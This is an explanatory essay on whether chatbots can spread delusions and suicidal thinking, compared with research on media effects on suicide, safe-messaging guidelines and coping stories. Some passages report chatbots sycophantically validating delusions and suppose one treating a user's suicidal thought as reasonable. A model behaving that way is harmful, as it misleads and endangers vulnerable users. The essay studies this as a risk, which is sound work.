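# Can chatbots spread unusual beliefs about the self the way media coverage spreads suicide?

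## What it would mean for a chatbot to spread a belief about the self

In 2000 the philosopher Carl Elliott published an article in *The Atlantic* about people who want a surgeon to remove a healthy arm or leg. Such people are few and mostly keep the wish secret, and Song's *Body Integrity Identity Disorder and the Ethics of Mutilation* notes that they were largely invisible to each other until the internet arrived. Elliott asked, "Can the mere description of a condition make it contagious?", a question quoted in *Completely incomplete*, a PopMatters blog post on the article. *Xenomelia* (Brugger, Lenggenhager and Giummarra, 2013), a review of research on the condition, cites Elliott on "contagious desires", although the surveys it collects show that most people with the wish date it to childhood.

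The same question now arises about AI chatbots such as ChatGPT. Journalists and doctors have described people who came to believe, over long conversations with a chatbot, that they had a spiritual mission, that the program was conscious or divine, or that it loved them. The press calls this "AI psychosis". *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) notes that the reported cases mostly involve delusions, with few hallucinations and little disordered thought. "AI-associated delusion" is therefore a more accurate term for a delusion that begins, grows or acquires its content during long use of a chatbot. Families have also alleged in lawsuits that chatbots encouraged suicidal relatives.

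Suicides tend to rise after the media publicise or portray one, a pattern researchers call the Werther effect. A chatbot that agrees with its users might similarly spread delusions, rare beliefs about identity and thoughts of self-harm. But "spread" can mean several things here, and each needs different evidence.

### Delusions, overvalued ideas and identity beliefs

A delusion is a false belief that a person holds with fixed conviction despite the evidence and that their culture does not share. For example, a man is certain that his neighbours listen to him through the bedroom wall. When a builder opens the wall and finds only plaster, the man concludes that the neighbours removed the microphone the night before. An overvalued idea also dominates a person's life, but the person can still recognise arguments against it. An amateur physicist with an overvalued idea might put two years and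 most of her savings into a theory of gravity. When a lecturer shows her a mistake in the algebra, she admits that it is a problem, but she starts work on the theory again on Monday.

An identity belief is a belief about who or what one is, such as that one is several people, a prophet, or someone whose true body has one leg. The term describes only the subject of the belief, while "delusion" and "overvalued idea" describe how a person holds it, so an identity belief may be a delusion, an overvalued idea or neither. People who want a leg amputated, for example, know that the leg is there and is theirs. For that reason the British Psychological Society, reporting on a study of such patients, did not class their experience as delusional.

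The line between delusions and other beliefs is less clear than the definitions imply. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual defines delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence", and the World Health Organization adds that the person's culture must not regard the belief as normal. Nielsen and Osler (2026), in *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, object that definitions of this kind make it hard to separate delusions from overvalued ideas, religious experience, superstition and conspiracy theories. The difficulty also arises in practice. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, had three people judge whether messages from chatbot conversations endorsed a delusion. The judges' agreement was 0.60 for the chatbots' messages and 0.53 for the users', on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1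 means complete agreement.

Belief in conscious AI can be common or unusual, depending on what exactly a person believes and how firmly. Au Yeung and colleagues cite a 2026 poll in which roughly 10% to 20% of American adults thought AI systems were already conscious. A belief that widespread is hardly foreign to the culture, and some philosophers take the possibility seriously. It is more unusual for a user to be certain that her own chatbot became conscious because of her, and to keep believing it whatever the evidence.

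A rare belief is not necessarily false or harmful. Some people are born with the heart on the right side of the chest, and a woman who says this of herself may hold a belief that is unusual, true and harmless. Belief in past lives is common in some countries and unusual in others, but moving between them doesn't change whether the belief is true. Harm depends on whether the person suffers, stops sleeping, spends the rent money or drops her friends. So a rise in the number of people with a rare identity belief is not bad in itself. Some of them may have found a word for something they had felt for years. Brugger and colleagues summarise a survey of 52 people who wanted an amputation, in which learning online that others shared the wish brought great relief.

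### Shaping, amplification, induction and transmission

Imagine Ruth, a 41-year-old bookkeeper who has slept badly since her divorce and talks to a chatbot most nights. By April she believes she is a prophet with a message from a mind inside the machine. Several histories could have led to this belief, and they differ in how Ruth was in January.

Suppose she was already unwell. For weeks ordinary events had seemed to carry a hidden meaning, but she could not say what it was until the chatbot suggested that she might be a messenger. This is **shaping**, in which existing distress takes on a particular content or name. Mehta and colleagues note that radio and television have long shaped the content of delusions without necessarily causing them. Nielsen and Osler similarly draw on the psychiatrist Karl Jaspers's distinction between the form of an experience (a perception, a memory, a hallucination)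 and its content, or what it is about. In their view, AI is new as content, but the grandiose, persecutory and romantic delusions in the reported cases are familiar to psychiatrists.

The evidence for shaping would be a doctor's note from January that records the distress, and a chat log in which the chatbot uses the word "prophet" before Ruth does. Across a population, shaping would make delusions about AI more common without changing the number of deluded people. It could still do harm, because what people believe affects what they do.

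Or perhaps Ruth wrote in January that she sometimes wondered whether God had chosen her, and laughed at herself for it. Every night the chatbot responded as if the idea were serious, and by April she no longer laughed at herself. **Amplification** makes a belief or urge that a person already has stronger. It also covers a passing thought of suicide that grows as a conversation dwells on it.

Amplification is hard to show because delusions can also grow unaided. A researcher needs to know how convinced Ruth was at several dates, and how convinced she would have become without the chatbot. Mehta and colleagues describe a rival account in which the chatbot's replies have little or no effect, and users' delusions would have taken much the same course anyway. An experiment that varied the chatbot's behaviour could settle this, but they judge that it would be unethical. They instead test whether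 a chatbot's earlier messages help to predict a user's later ones, beyond what the user's own earlier messages predict. If they do, the chatbot is more likely to be influencing the user. In the logs of nineteen people who had experienced delusions, the chatbot's messages did help with this prediction. This is better evidence than a bare correlation, though something the logs do not record, such as a run of sleepless nights, could still affect both sides of the conversation. *AI Psychosis* (2026) reports a rise in delusion-related language over long exchanges, which also fits amplification, but its score measures wording, which can change without any change in conviction.

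In a third history, Ruth was well. She used the chatbot for spreadsheets and had no sense of mission or odd experiences, but she came to believe she was a prophet. **Induction** produces a belief or urge in someone who showed no sign of it. It is the most alarming possibility and the hardest to establish, since a clean medical record means only that nobody had noticed anything. Coincidence is also a serious problem. If two people in every ten thousand have a first psychotic episode in a given year, a billion chatbot users would include 200,000 such people even if chatbots had no effect. Ruth's case history alone could not show whether she was one of them. Researchers would need to find that first episodes are more common among users than among similar non-users, or that they become more common as use grows. Nielsen and Osler criticize the label "AI psychosis" for covering both the worsening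 of an existing illness and the onset of a new one without distinguishing them.

**Transmission** means that a belief passes from one person to another. For example, Ruth posts her conversations on a forum, and a stranger called Paul reads them and comes to believe in the same message from the same machine. Psychiatrists know a small-scale version as *folie à deux*, in which two people who are close come to share a delusion. Au Yeung and colleagues suggest that a digital *folie à deux* may be the nearest analogy to what happens between user and chatbot, but they doubt that it fully fits. One reason for doubt is that both people hold the belief in the classic case, whereas nobody has shown that a chatbot believes anything, even when it produces the words of a believer. The evidence for transmission from Ruth to Paul would be that Ruth held the belief first, that Paul adopted it after reading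 her posts, and that their beliefs share peculiar details he was unlikely to have invented or picked up elsewhere.

### One source or many carriers

Epidemiologists distinguish common-source spread from person-to-person spread. In common-source spread, one source affects many people, even if they never meet. A contaminated well, for example, sickens people who drink from it, and the outbreak fades after someone closes the well. In person-to-person spread, each new case comes from an earlier one. Influenza spreads this way through households and friendships, and continues long after the first patient has recovered.

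A chatbot could act as a common source, like the well. If the same model nudged Ruth and a thousand strangers toward the same idea, their beliefs would be similar without any contact between them, heavier users would be at greater risk, and new cases would fall when the company changed the model. Paul's case is an example of person-to-person spread, which the internet had made easier before chatbots existed. Pickens, in *Social Media Is a New Vector For Mass Psychogenic Illness*, summarises the view of sociologist Robert Bartholomew, who has studied more than 600 cases of mass hysteria, that people no longer have to share a room with someone who has the symptoms to develop them. Common-source and person-to-person spread can also feed each other. Developers train models on public text, so a later model might be trained on Ruth's forum posts and spread her belief to people who never saw the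 forum.

Private chats show some sign of a common source. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), a study of conversations that users submitted, found that participants shared a worry that a company would erase their "unique", "conscious" chatbot. Mehta and colleagues also found many users who believed that their chatbot was sentient or that they had made it so. A shared habit in the models would explain the resemblance, but so would decades of films and novels about machines that become conscious, or the way researchers found the users. Mehta and colleagues recruited through media contacts and a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them, and people with similar experiences are more likely to find the same group.

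### A news story and a private conversation

A news story about a suicide reaches many readers in the same words on the same day. Critics can object to the wording, and editors can follow rules for it. Researchers can date the exposure and compare the weeks before with the weeks after.

Usually only the user reads a chatbot's replies, and friends and editors normally see none of the conversation. The model generates each reply from the earlier messages, so a user who has mentioned her divorce and her sleepless nights receives sentences about them. A newspaper reader has to apply someone else's story to himself, whereas the chatbot's reply is already about the user. Au Yeung and colleagues contrast social media, where influence runs largely one way, with chatbot conversations, where the user shapes the model's output turn by turn and the output shapes the user's beliefs in return.

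Yet a chatbot's bad habits can affect far more people than a friend's. More than a billion people now use AI, and most of their conversations are with a handful of models, each of which behaves much the same way wherever it runs. If a model goes along with a false premise in one conversation in a thousand, ten million conversations a day will contain ten thousand such replies, all different.

Because chats are private, their effects are harder to study than those of news stories. The one exception is when a company releases a more agreeable model or withdraws one. The change then reaches many users at nearly the same time, and researchers can use its date much as they use the date of a headline. Private chats also have an advantage for safety. A chat may contain clear evidence that the user is in danger, and the chatbot can adjust its reply accordingly, while a newspaper cannot respond to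 an individual reader.

### Why chatbots agree, and what agreement removes

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with and flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, and it comes partly from training. A language model first learns to continue text. Developers then have people rate its replies and adjust the model to make highly rated kinds of reply more likely. Au Yeung and colleagues report research in which raters preferred answers that matched their own beliefs, whether or not the answers were correct. Even a slight preference can matter. If raters chose the agreeable reply over the accurate one 55 times in 100, a model adjusted all the way toward the higher expected rating would give the agreeable reply every time. Real models are less extreme because developers limit the adjustment and also reward accuracy, but training still pushes them toward agreement, even if nobody intends it. Au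 Yeung and colleagues take the presence of sycophancy in models from rival companies as a sign that the cause is general. They also cite a test, SYCON-Bench, in which tuning of this broad kind made sycophancy stronger.

An agreeable assistant is merely irritating for most requests, but for Ruth it may matter a good deal. A friend's agreement gives her some evidence because the friend might have disagreed. A listener who would have agreed in any case gives her none, but the agreement may feel the same, and it is available at three in the morning. Friends also change the subject, ask what her sister thinks, and look worried. They can validate her feelings by saying that her nights sound frightening, without validating the belief that she is a prophet. Nielsen and Osler suggest that a sycophantic chatbot can leave a person feeling in touch with a shared world, because something always answers,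 while she settles into an increasingly private one. They call this "existential drift" and think it can happen without a delusion.

Mehta and colleagues point out that contradicting a delusion often fails, so a chatbot that simply argued with Ruth in April might not help her much. If friends' doubts protect people, they probably do so mostly earlier, in the weeks when she could still laugh at the idea.

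## Suicide deaths after media coverage: population studies

Researchers count the suicides in the weeks after a publicised suicide and compare them with the number they would have expected without the story. They use this comparison because they cannot show the story to half a country and hide it from the other half. Nobody can observe the expected number, so much of the argument in this field is about how to estimate it. Suicides vary with the season and national rates drift over the years, so a rise after a famous death in April may just be the usual spring rise.

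Anyone affected by this subject can call the Samaritans in the UK, free and at any hour, on 116 123. The US crisis line is 988.

The sociologist David Phillips named the Werther effect after Goethe's 1774 novel, whose hero dies by suicide and which several cities banned for fear of imitation. In *The influence of suggestion on suicide* (1974), Phillips collected the suicides reported on the front page of the *New York Times* between 1947 and 1967. He compared the number of US suicides in the month of the story with the average for the same month in the years before and after, which removes the effect of the season and any steady trend. For example, Daniel Burros, a Ku Klux Klan leader, died by suicide at the start of November 1965, and the United States recorded 1,710 suicides that month. There were 1,639 in November 1964 and 1,665 in November 1966, an average of 1,652, so November 1965 had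 58 more than expected. When a story broke after the 23rd of a month, Phillips used the following month.

Some stories fell in the same month, so he had 33 comparisons for 35 stories. Suicides exceeded the expected number in 26 of them. If the stories had no effect and rises and falls were equally likely, 26 or more rises would occur about seven times in 10,000. The excess totaled about 2,000 deaths over the month of each story and the month after it.

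### The 2020 meta-analysis

More than 150 studies of media and suicide followed, and their quality varied widely. *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues, *BMJ*, 2020) is a meta-analysis, which pools the results of separate studies and gives more weight to the precise ones. It included only studies that counted deaths by suicide before and after non-fictional coverage, with a follow-up of two months at most. It excluded data from before the end of the Second World War and studies with critical flaws. It also excluded studies confined to one group, such as teenagers, because findings from a subgroup may not hold for the whole population. That left 31 studies. The main results were based on the 20 judged to be at moderate risk of bias, the best grade any study received.

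After coverage of a celebrity's suicide, suicides in the general population rose by an estimated 13% (95% confidence interval 8% to 18%, from 14 studies). The studies typically followed deaths for 28 days. Where the coverage reported the celebrity's method, deaths by that method rose by 30% (18% to 44%, from 11 studies).

General reporting, meaning any news item about suicide, showed no clear association with suicide deaths. Each additional article was associated with a 0.2% rise, with an interval from a 0.3% fall to a 0.8% rise. This estimate came from only five studies, most of them from the same part of the world, and they typically tracked deaths only through the next day. It is also easy to misread beside the other two figures, because it measures the effect of one article, whereas the 13% measures the effect of everything published about a celebrity's death. If each article added 0.2%,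 sixty articles would add about 13%, but the data are equally consistent with no effect. The estimate also combines reports that might do harm with reports that might help, since none of the five studies graded articles by how they treated suicide.

The University of Bristol's *Suicide and the media* (2020) applies the celebrity figure, a 13% rise, to deaths in the UK. In 2018, 6,507 people there died by suicide, about 542 a month, so a 13% rise would mean about 70 more deaths in a month, with a confidence interval of roughly 43 to 98. The added risk to any one reader is tiny, about one death for every million people in the country, and the total is this large only because almost everyone hears the news.

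The figure of 70 deaths does not apply to every celebrity suicide. The studies' results differed far more than chance would explain, and Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues wrote that no single true effect exists. The average rise was 17% in studies of entertainers and 8% in studies of other celebrities, some of whom were regional politicians most people would not have recognised. Three of the 14 studies were about the actor Robin Williams, who died in 2014. When only one of those three was included, the average fell to 10%.

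### Fictional suicides and "13 Reasons Why"

The evidence on fiction is much thinner. *Systematic review and meta-analyses of suicidal outcomes following fictional portrayals of suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Kirchner and colleagues, 2021) found twelve usable studies, six of deaths and six of attempts, but only two in each group met the standard for the main analysis. The two studies of deaths gave a pooled rise of 18% (interval 9% to 27%). The two studies of attempts gave a pooled rise of 33%, but the interval ran from a fall of 16% to a rise of 109%, too wide to show whether attempts rose or fell. There were also signs that studies finding no effect had gone unpublished.

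The 18% figure pools two studies, both of the Netflix series "13 Reasons Why" and both led by members of the review team. It is therefore a finding about one programme, and it is only as reliable as the original analyses, which other researchers dispute.

Netflix released the whole first season of *13 Reasons Why* on 31 March 2017. The series tells the story of a high-school girl who dies by suicide and leaves recordings about the people she holds responsible. Suicide-prevention organisations immediately objected that it showed the death explicitly and made seeking help look futile. Netflix does not publish its viewing figures, so Niederkrotenthaler, Stack and colleagues (2019), in *Association of Increased Youth Suicides in the United States*, used Twitter and Instagram posts to identify when people were watching, and chose April to June. They estimated 94 more suicides than expected in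 those months among Americans aged 10 to 19, a rise of 13%, and reported no rise in older age groups. The proportional rise was larger in girls (22%) than in boys (12%).

In *Association Between the Release of Netflix's 13 Reasons Why and Suicide Rates*, Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues (2020) found that the suicide rate among people aged 10 to 17 rose 29% in April. They estimated 195 additional deaths by the end of the year. As a check, they ran the same analysis on homicides, which should respond to general social upheaval but not to a drama about suicide, and found no change. Two results fit this explanation less well. They had predicted a stronger effect in girls, but only boys showed a statistically significant rise. The suicide rate was also already above the forecast in March, before anyone could watch the series.

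Romer (2020), in *Reanalysis of the Bridge et al. study of suicide*, removed the long-term trend from the same monthly figures in a different way. The April rise in boys remained, but it was no larger than the March rise, and there was no sustained rise over the three months after the release. The small April increase in girls could have been chance. Romer concluded that monthly national figures could not support the claim that the series had caused deaths.

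In *Formal Comment*, Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues (2020) replied that Romer had replicated their main finding, the April rise in suicides among boys. They attributed the March rise to Netflix advertising the series to young people throughout that month. They added that a boy in the series also attempts suicide, which gave male viewers someone to identify with, and that Romer had ignored seasonal variation in suicides. In *Reanalysis of the effects of "13 Reasons Why"*, Romer (2020) doubted that a trailer could do as much harm as thirteen episodes, and cited research that found no noticeable rise in Google searches about suicide until April 6.

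Much of the disagreement is about how many suicides would have been expected without the series. Suicide among American teenagers had been rising since 2008, and among young men aged 15 to 19 it rose by 20% between 2016 and 2017. Bridge and colleagues counted the 195 deaths against a forecast that extends a straight line. If the real trend was curving upwards, that forecast was too low, and the gap would look like an effect of the series. When Romer allowed for the curve, most of the later excess disappeared.

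*Seasonal changes in adolescent suicide explain controversial 13 Reasons Why findings*, from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, describes Romer's later analysis of weekly suicide counts from 2013 to 2018. Adolescent suicides rise every spring and fall during the summer holidays, and after Romer adjusted for this pattern, the apparent effect of the series disappeared. Niederkrotenthaler, Tran and colleagues (2024) replied in a *Letter to the Editor* that his critique gave no valid reason to doubt the earlier findings. Romer (2023) defended the critique in his own *Letter to the Editor*.

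The March rise is the most serious problem for the claim that the series caused deaths, and the advertising campaign is a weak explanation for it. Yet Romer's analyses do not show that the series was harmless. Before the release, about 116 Americans aged 10 to 17 died by suicide in an average month. Chance typically moves such a count by ten or eleven, so a true effect of 10% would be hard to see in any one month. In contrast to Romer's results, *Towards the Influence of Media on Suicidality*, a systematic review, reports that admissions for suicidal reasons rose in the first months after the release in all the available studies of young patients. Those studies face the same difficulty with trends and seasons. National totals also record only the net result, which could hide opposite effects on different viewers. In a survey that Romer and colleagues ran around the second season, viewers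 who stopped partway were at greater risk afterwards, while those who watched to the end were at lower risk.

### Could something else explain the rise?

The evidence on celebrities is far stronger than the evidence on one television series, but both rely on before-and-after counts, which cannot prove a cause. No one knows whether the people who died had seen the coverage.

Grief is one rival explanation, because a famous person's death saddens many people and bereavement is itself a risk factor for suicide. Phillips tested this with the deaths of eight American presidents, who were better known and more widely mourned than most of the people on his list. Suicides rose after five of the deaths and fell after three, about what chance would produce. Eight cases are too few to exclude a modest effect of grief, but they show no sign of a large one. He also considered whether coroners who had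 just read about a suicide were more likely to record a doubtful death as suicide. If so, accidental deaths should have fallen as suicides rose, and he found no evidence that this accounted for the effect.

Economic conditions are harder to rule out as an explanation. *Imitation and Suicide* (1984) extended Phillips's data to 1977 and again found a rise after prominent suicides. That rise may have reflected the business cycle, since suicides increase in downturns and prominent people may also be more likely to die by suicide in those years. Later studies with daily or weekly counts are less open to this objection, because a downturn seldom begins in the same week as a prominent suicide.

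The published studies may also be a biased selection. If researchers who find a rise publish it and those who find nothing do not, the average will be too high. In the 2020 meta-analysis, the results on celebrity deaths included too few small or null effects, which is the pattern such selection would produce. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues accepted that they might have overestimated the association. The results on suicide method did not show this pattern. *Changes in suicide rates following media reports on celebrity suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Fu and colleagues, 2012), which pooled a smaller set of ten studies, did not show it either, and also found a rise. The true average may therefore be below 13%, although it would take many unpublished null results to bring it to zero.

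The sociologist Émile Durkheim argued in the nineteenth century that suggestion only hastens suicides that would have happened anyway. If so, suicides should rise after a story and then dip below the usual level, because the people who would have died in later months are already dead. Phillips found no such dip, though he conceded that some suicides might have happened years early, which his data could not reveal. *A Study of the Impact of Thirteen Celebrity Suicides*, which covers South Korea from 2005 to 2009, describes an effect that mostly faded but left a small lasting increase, whereas Durkheim's account predicts a dip.

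Some studies find no significant rise in suicides after media coverage. In the five months after Robin Williams's death, suicides rose by about 10% in the United States, Canada and Australia. Pitman, Fink and Whitley (2021), in *Patterns of suicide mortality in England and Wales*, looked for the same rise in those two countries and counted 2,051 deaths where their model predicted 1,949. The difference was not statistically significant, but the count was 5% above the prediction, so the data fit a small effect about as well as no effect. Pitman et al. suggested that Williams was less popular in Britain, where *Mrs Doubtfire* had earned $0.55 per head of population against $0.84 in North America, or that British papers had been more restrained. They had little confidence in the second explanation because other journalists had severely criticised the British coverage.

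### Dose, similarity and method

If coverage causes deaths, more coverage should cause more of them. Phillips sorted his 35 stories by the number of days each had spent on the front page of the *New York Daily News*. The average excess was 25 deaths for stories that never appeared there, 29 for one day, 35 for two, 83 for three and 198 for four. The excess rose with each extra day, but 30 of the stories are in the first two groups, which hardly differ, and the last group contains only Marilyn Monroe's death. His comparison between countries is more persuasive. When a story made the front page in New York but not in the London *Daily Mirror*, suicides in England and Wales fell slightly on average. After the two deaths that the *Mirror* put on its front page, suicides there rose by 14%.

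People also seem to respond more to the death of someone like themselves. Ha and Yang (2021), in *The Werther effect of celebrity suicides*, used daily records from South Korea between 2005 and 2018 and found that suicides rose by 16% within a day of the reports. The response was stronger among people of the same gender as the celebrity. Admiration may also matter. *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect*, a literature review, concludes that imitation follows the deaths of entertainers and political figures but not those of notorious villains. A villain's death can get as much coverage as an entertainer's, so the amount of coverage cannot be the whole explanation.

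The best evidence is that suicides rise by the particular method a newspaper has just described. Grief or a recession might raise suicides in general, but neither would explain a particular rise in that method. Total suicides rise too, so the coverage is not merely changing the method used by people who would have died anyway. Together, the two results are difficult to explain unless some people are responding to the coverage itself. The evidence from method is weaker for "13 Reasons Why", because deaths by the method it showed were too rare to analyse, and the increase that Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues measured was in a different one.

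### Which of these features could a private conversation have?

None of these studies measured private conversation, and a before-and-after count would probably miss its effects. Streaming has already weakened the method, because viewers no longer watch on the same evening, and chatbot use seldom has a common date to count from. If chatbots raised suicides in the UK by 1%, spread evenly through the year, there would be 65 more deaths a year, or five or six a month. Chance alone moves the monthly count by about 23, so the national figures would look normal. The research on media can still help identify which features are dangerous.

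Prominence is the feature a chatbot most clearly lacks. News of a celebrity's death reaches millions of people at once, and its influence comes partly from the celebrity's status. A private chat usually isn't about someone who has died. The 13% figure therefore can't be used to estimate chatbots' effect, even in cases where families allege that a chatbot contributed to a death.

Identification could take another form with a chatbot, because its replies are already about the user. It is unclear whether this has the same effect as identifying with someone who has died. The closest parallel would be a conversation about a friend's or a celebrity's suicide, or a role-play in which a character dies.

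A chatbot could give details about suicide methods if its safeguards failed, and it could answer follow-up questions. The research applies more directly to this than to anything else a chatbot might do, because information about a method can spread without a famous person. *When severe violence becomes a script* (2026) cites a study in which prominent newspaper coverage, particularly coverage that described the method, was associated with the start of suicide clusters among adolescents.

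Finally, Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues suggest that repeated reports may make suicide seem an acceptable way to cope with difficulties. They cite research in which suicides were more likely to increase after stories that made suicide look inevitable. An agreeable chatbot could make suicide seem acceptable without mentioning anyone else's death. For example, if a user writes that her family would be better off without her, the chatbot might treat this as a sad but reasonable conclusion and so amplify a thought she already had. The studies of general reporting found no clear harm from the mere mention of suicide, and stories about people who came through a crisis may even protect readers, so avoiding the subject altogether is not an obvious remedy.

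## Safe-messaging guidelines and whether they work

In 2000, the World Health Organization (WHO) first advised journalists on how to report a suicide without the features that seem to encourage imitation. *Preventing suicide* (2023), the fourth and current edition of that advice, lists six dos and eight don'ts. Niederkrotenthaler, who led the meta-analysis of celebrity suicides, was one of the two people responsible for it.

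| What WHO asks of journalists | The reason |
|---|---|
| Say where to find help, preferably at the start | The story may itself distress a reader. A few services are enough, because a long list can overwhelm people |
| Give accurate facts about suicide and its prevention | Reports that repeat myths are more likely to lead to imitation |
| Tell stories of people who coped | Readers in difficulty may adopt the same strategies |
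| Take particular care with celebrities | Glorifying the death can suggest that society approves of it |
| Take care when interviewing bereaved people and survivors | They may be in crisis themselves, and grief can distort memory |
| Recognise that the work affects journalists | They may need support too |
| Don't lead with the story or repeat it unduly | Further suicidal behaviour is more likely after prominent, repeated stories |
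| Don't describe the method | Vulnerable readers may copy it, and new methods can spread quickly |
| Don't name the place | Imitation has followed reports that named well-known places |
| Don't sensationalise, romanticise or normalise suicide, or present it as a solution | Readers may come to see it as a common response to trouble |
| Don't give a single cause | It is inaccurate, and readers with the same problem may identify with the person who died |
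| Don't write sensational headlines | A headline exists to attract attention, and often someone other than the reporter writes it |
| Don't use pictures, recordings or links from the scene | Vulnerable readers may remember them later, during a crisis |
| Don't report the details of a suicide note | This can romanticise the death and distress the family |

WHO also warns against making a survivor look heroic, because readers in crisis may feel that such a recovery is beyond them. It says that too many stories about suicide can harm a community even when each one is helpful. It discourages "myths versus facts" articles because people tend to remember the myths, although it includes such a list in an annex.

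The rule about methods has the best support, because deaths by the reported method rose by 30% in the pooled studies. The rules on headlines, pictures and notes are harder to test separately, because lurid front-page stories, like those linked to clusters of teenage suicides, tend to have all these features at once.

Young people also talk about suicide among themselves, without an editor. Orygen, an Australian youth mental health organisation, wrote the #chatsafe guidelines for them in 2018. *#chatsafe 2.0. updated guidelines to support young people to communicate safely online* (Robinson, Thorn and colleagues, 2023) describes the second edition, which has 191 items. The items cover creating and viewing posts about suicide and self-harm, livestreams, games and pacts, and talking about someone who has died, and they include advice for influencers. According to Orygen's *#chatsafe* page, the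 guide is also for anyone replying to another person's post, which is much closer to conversation than anything in WHO's list.

Robinson and colleagues chose the items by the Delphi method, in which panels of experts rate proposed statements and keep those they agree on. This shows what experts think is safe, but not whether following the advice prevents harm. Orygen reports that a #chatsafe social media campaign made young people more confident about discussing suicide online and feel safer doing so, but neither result measures suicidal thoughts or behaviour.

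### The Vienna subway

The best-known evidence that guidelines save lives comes from Vienna. In the mid-1980s the press sensationalised suicides on the city's subway, and the number of suicides there rose from 1984 to mid-1987. The Austrian Association for Suicide Prevention then wrote guidelines and asked newspapers to stop or minimise their reporting of these deaths. According to *Strategies for Reducing Suicide at Railroads*, a review, suicides and attempts on the subway fell from 19 in the first half of 1987 to 3 in the second half. Over the next five years, the reduction held at about 75%.

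Chance is a poor explanation for such a sharp fall. If each of the 22 cases had been equally likely in either half of the year, a split at least this uneven would happen about nine times in 10,000. But campaigners tend to act when numbers are at their worst, and numbers are likely to fall after an unusual peak whatever anyone does. The low numbers in later years don't rule this out, because they would also be expected if the mid-1980s had been exceptional.

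Later analyses mostly support the guidelines. *Suicide epidemics* cites a time-series study that accounted for existing trends, confirmed the fall, and attributed it to changes in the amount and quality of reporting. WHO adds that Austria's national suicide rate also fell after the guidelines were repeatedly distributed, most clearly in regions where the media cooperated closely. This regional difference is useful evidence because a purely national cause should have affected every region alike, though the regions may have differed in other ways.

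Other results fit less well. *Strategies for Reducing Suicide at Railroads* notes that the original researchers found no significant association between clusters of subway suicides and media reports, although they had so few cases that they could have missed a real one. *The socio-environmental determinants of railway suicide* describes a study in which, during a period of heavy media coverage, subway suicides rose with the number of open stations. A growing network might therefore explain part of a rise like Vienna's, but it is unlikely to explain the fall, since cities seldom close stations.

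WHO also credits the guidelines with a 20% fall in Vienna's overall suicide rate. The drop in subway suicides cannot explain most of that fall. Even counting attempts as deaths, there were 16 fewer subway cases in six months, which would be 32 in a year. That would be a 20% fall only if the city had about 160 suicides a year, and Vienna, with about 1.5 million people, had considerably more. Either restrained reporting prevented many suicides elsewhere in the city, or the rate was falling for other reasons.

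The guidelines probably helped, given the separate evidence on reported methods, but nobody can say how much of the 75% was due to them. Measuring that would have required an experiment that introduced the guidelines in randomly chosen cities and compared them with the rest. Vienna had no such comparison, and *Interventions to reduce suicides at suicide hotspots*, a systematic review, found no other study of reporting guidelines at a particular site.

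### Stories about surviving a crisis

The **Papageno effect** is a fall in suicides or suicidal thoughts after stories of people who coped with a crisis. Niederkrotenthaler and an Austrian team named it in 2010 after a character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* who considers suicide when he believes he has lost the woman he loves, until others remind him that he has alternatives. The team had found that suicides declined after the press ran such stories, in areas where they reached a large share of the population. *Is the narrative the message?* later found a similar decline after coping stories, a rise after harmful ones and no substantial change after reports that were neither.

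Researchers can test coping stories in randomised trials, which they cannot do with celebrity deaths. *Effects of media stories of hope and recovery on suicidal ideation* (Niederkrotenthaler, Till and colleagues, 2022) pooled eight such trials with 2,350 participants. In one trial, some people read a newspaper article about a man who survived a crisis with the help of a crisis line, while others read an article by the same journalist about residents annoyed by a local infrastructure project.

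The main analysis covered the 569 participants who were more vulnerable to suicide, drawn from the six trials of personal stories. Those who had seen a coping story scored 0.22 standard deviations lower for suicidal thinking than the comparison group (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.39 lower). This effect is small: the average person in the story group would score lower than about 59% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if the stories had no effect. Among all participants in the same trials, the difference was 0.06 standard deviations and could easily have been chance. The stories had no clear effect on willingness to seek help.

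The measures make the result weaker than it looks. Only one of the six trials used a questionnaire about suicidal thoughts. Four asked about reasons for living or beliefs about coping, and one used a reaction-time test. The trial that asked about suicidal thoughts tested an Australian television documentary called *Man Up* and found almost no difference among the more vulnerable men (0.02). The team also made the analysis of vulnerable people its main one after registering its plan, and its members had run all eight trials. No trial followed people for more than four weeks.

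WHO describes eight randomised trials as having identified protective effects, but Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues counted four with some benefit for suicidal thinking and four with no significant change. *Digital health interventions for suicide prevention among LGBTQ* reports that a later trial of videos for LGBTQ young people found no overall effect on suicidal thoughts but a greater intention to seek help. The evidence that coping stories are safe for vulnerable people is stronger than the evidence that they help, because the pooled result makes harm on average unlikely.

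### A song about a crisis line

In April 2017, the American rapper Logic released a song whose title was the phone number of the national crisis line. In the song, a person who wants to die calls the line and talks to a counsellor, and the video shows a young man whose life improves after the call. In *Association of Logic's hip hop song*, Niederkrotenthaler, Tran and colleagues (2021) used Twitter posts to identify 34 days when the public was paying attention to the song: three after its release, 28 after Logic performed it at the MTV awards, and three after the Grammys.

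The line received 9,915 more calls than expected in those 34 days, a rise of 6.9% (interval 4.6% to 9.2%). There were 245 fewer suicides than expected, a fall of 5.5% (0.8% to 10.1%). The model allowed for season, trend, several celebrity suicides and *13 Reasons Why*, which came out four weeks before the song.

The evidence that calls rose is much stronger than the evidence that suicides fell. Calls rose significantly after each of the three events, and most after the MTV performance. The fall in suicides was significant only for the three events together, not for any one of them. Suicides were slightly above the expected number during two smaller peaks of attention, when the video came out and when the news reported the rise in calls. When Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues added these days to the analysis, the association with suicides was no longer significant.

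The two estimates are also hard to connect. If the extra calls had prevented all 245 deaths, one in forty would have saved a life, which seems high for a line that normally took about 4,200 calls a day. The song may have helped people who never called, or the true reduction may have been smaller. Nobody knows whether the callers had heard the song. Still, the song made a crisis line better known without any sign of an increase in deaths. Calling probably also helps. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures for individuals with suicid-related thoughts* found nine studies of telephone crisis lines, all of which reported less suicidal distress after the call.

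### Does asking about suicide plant the idea?

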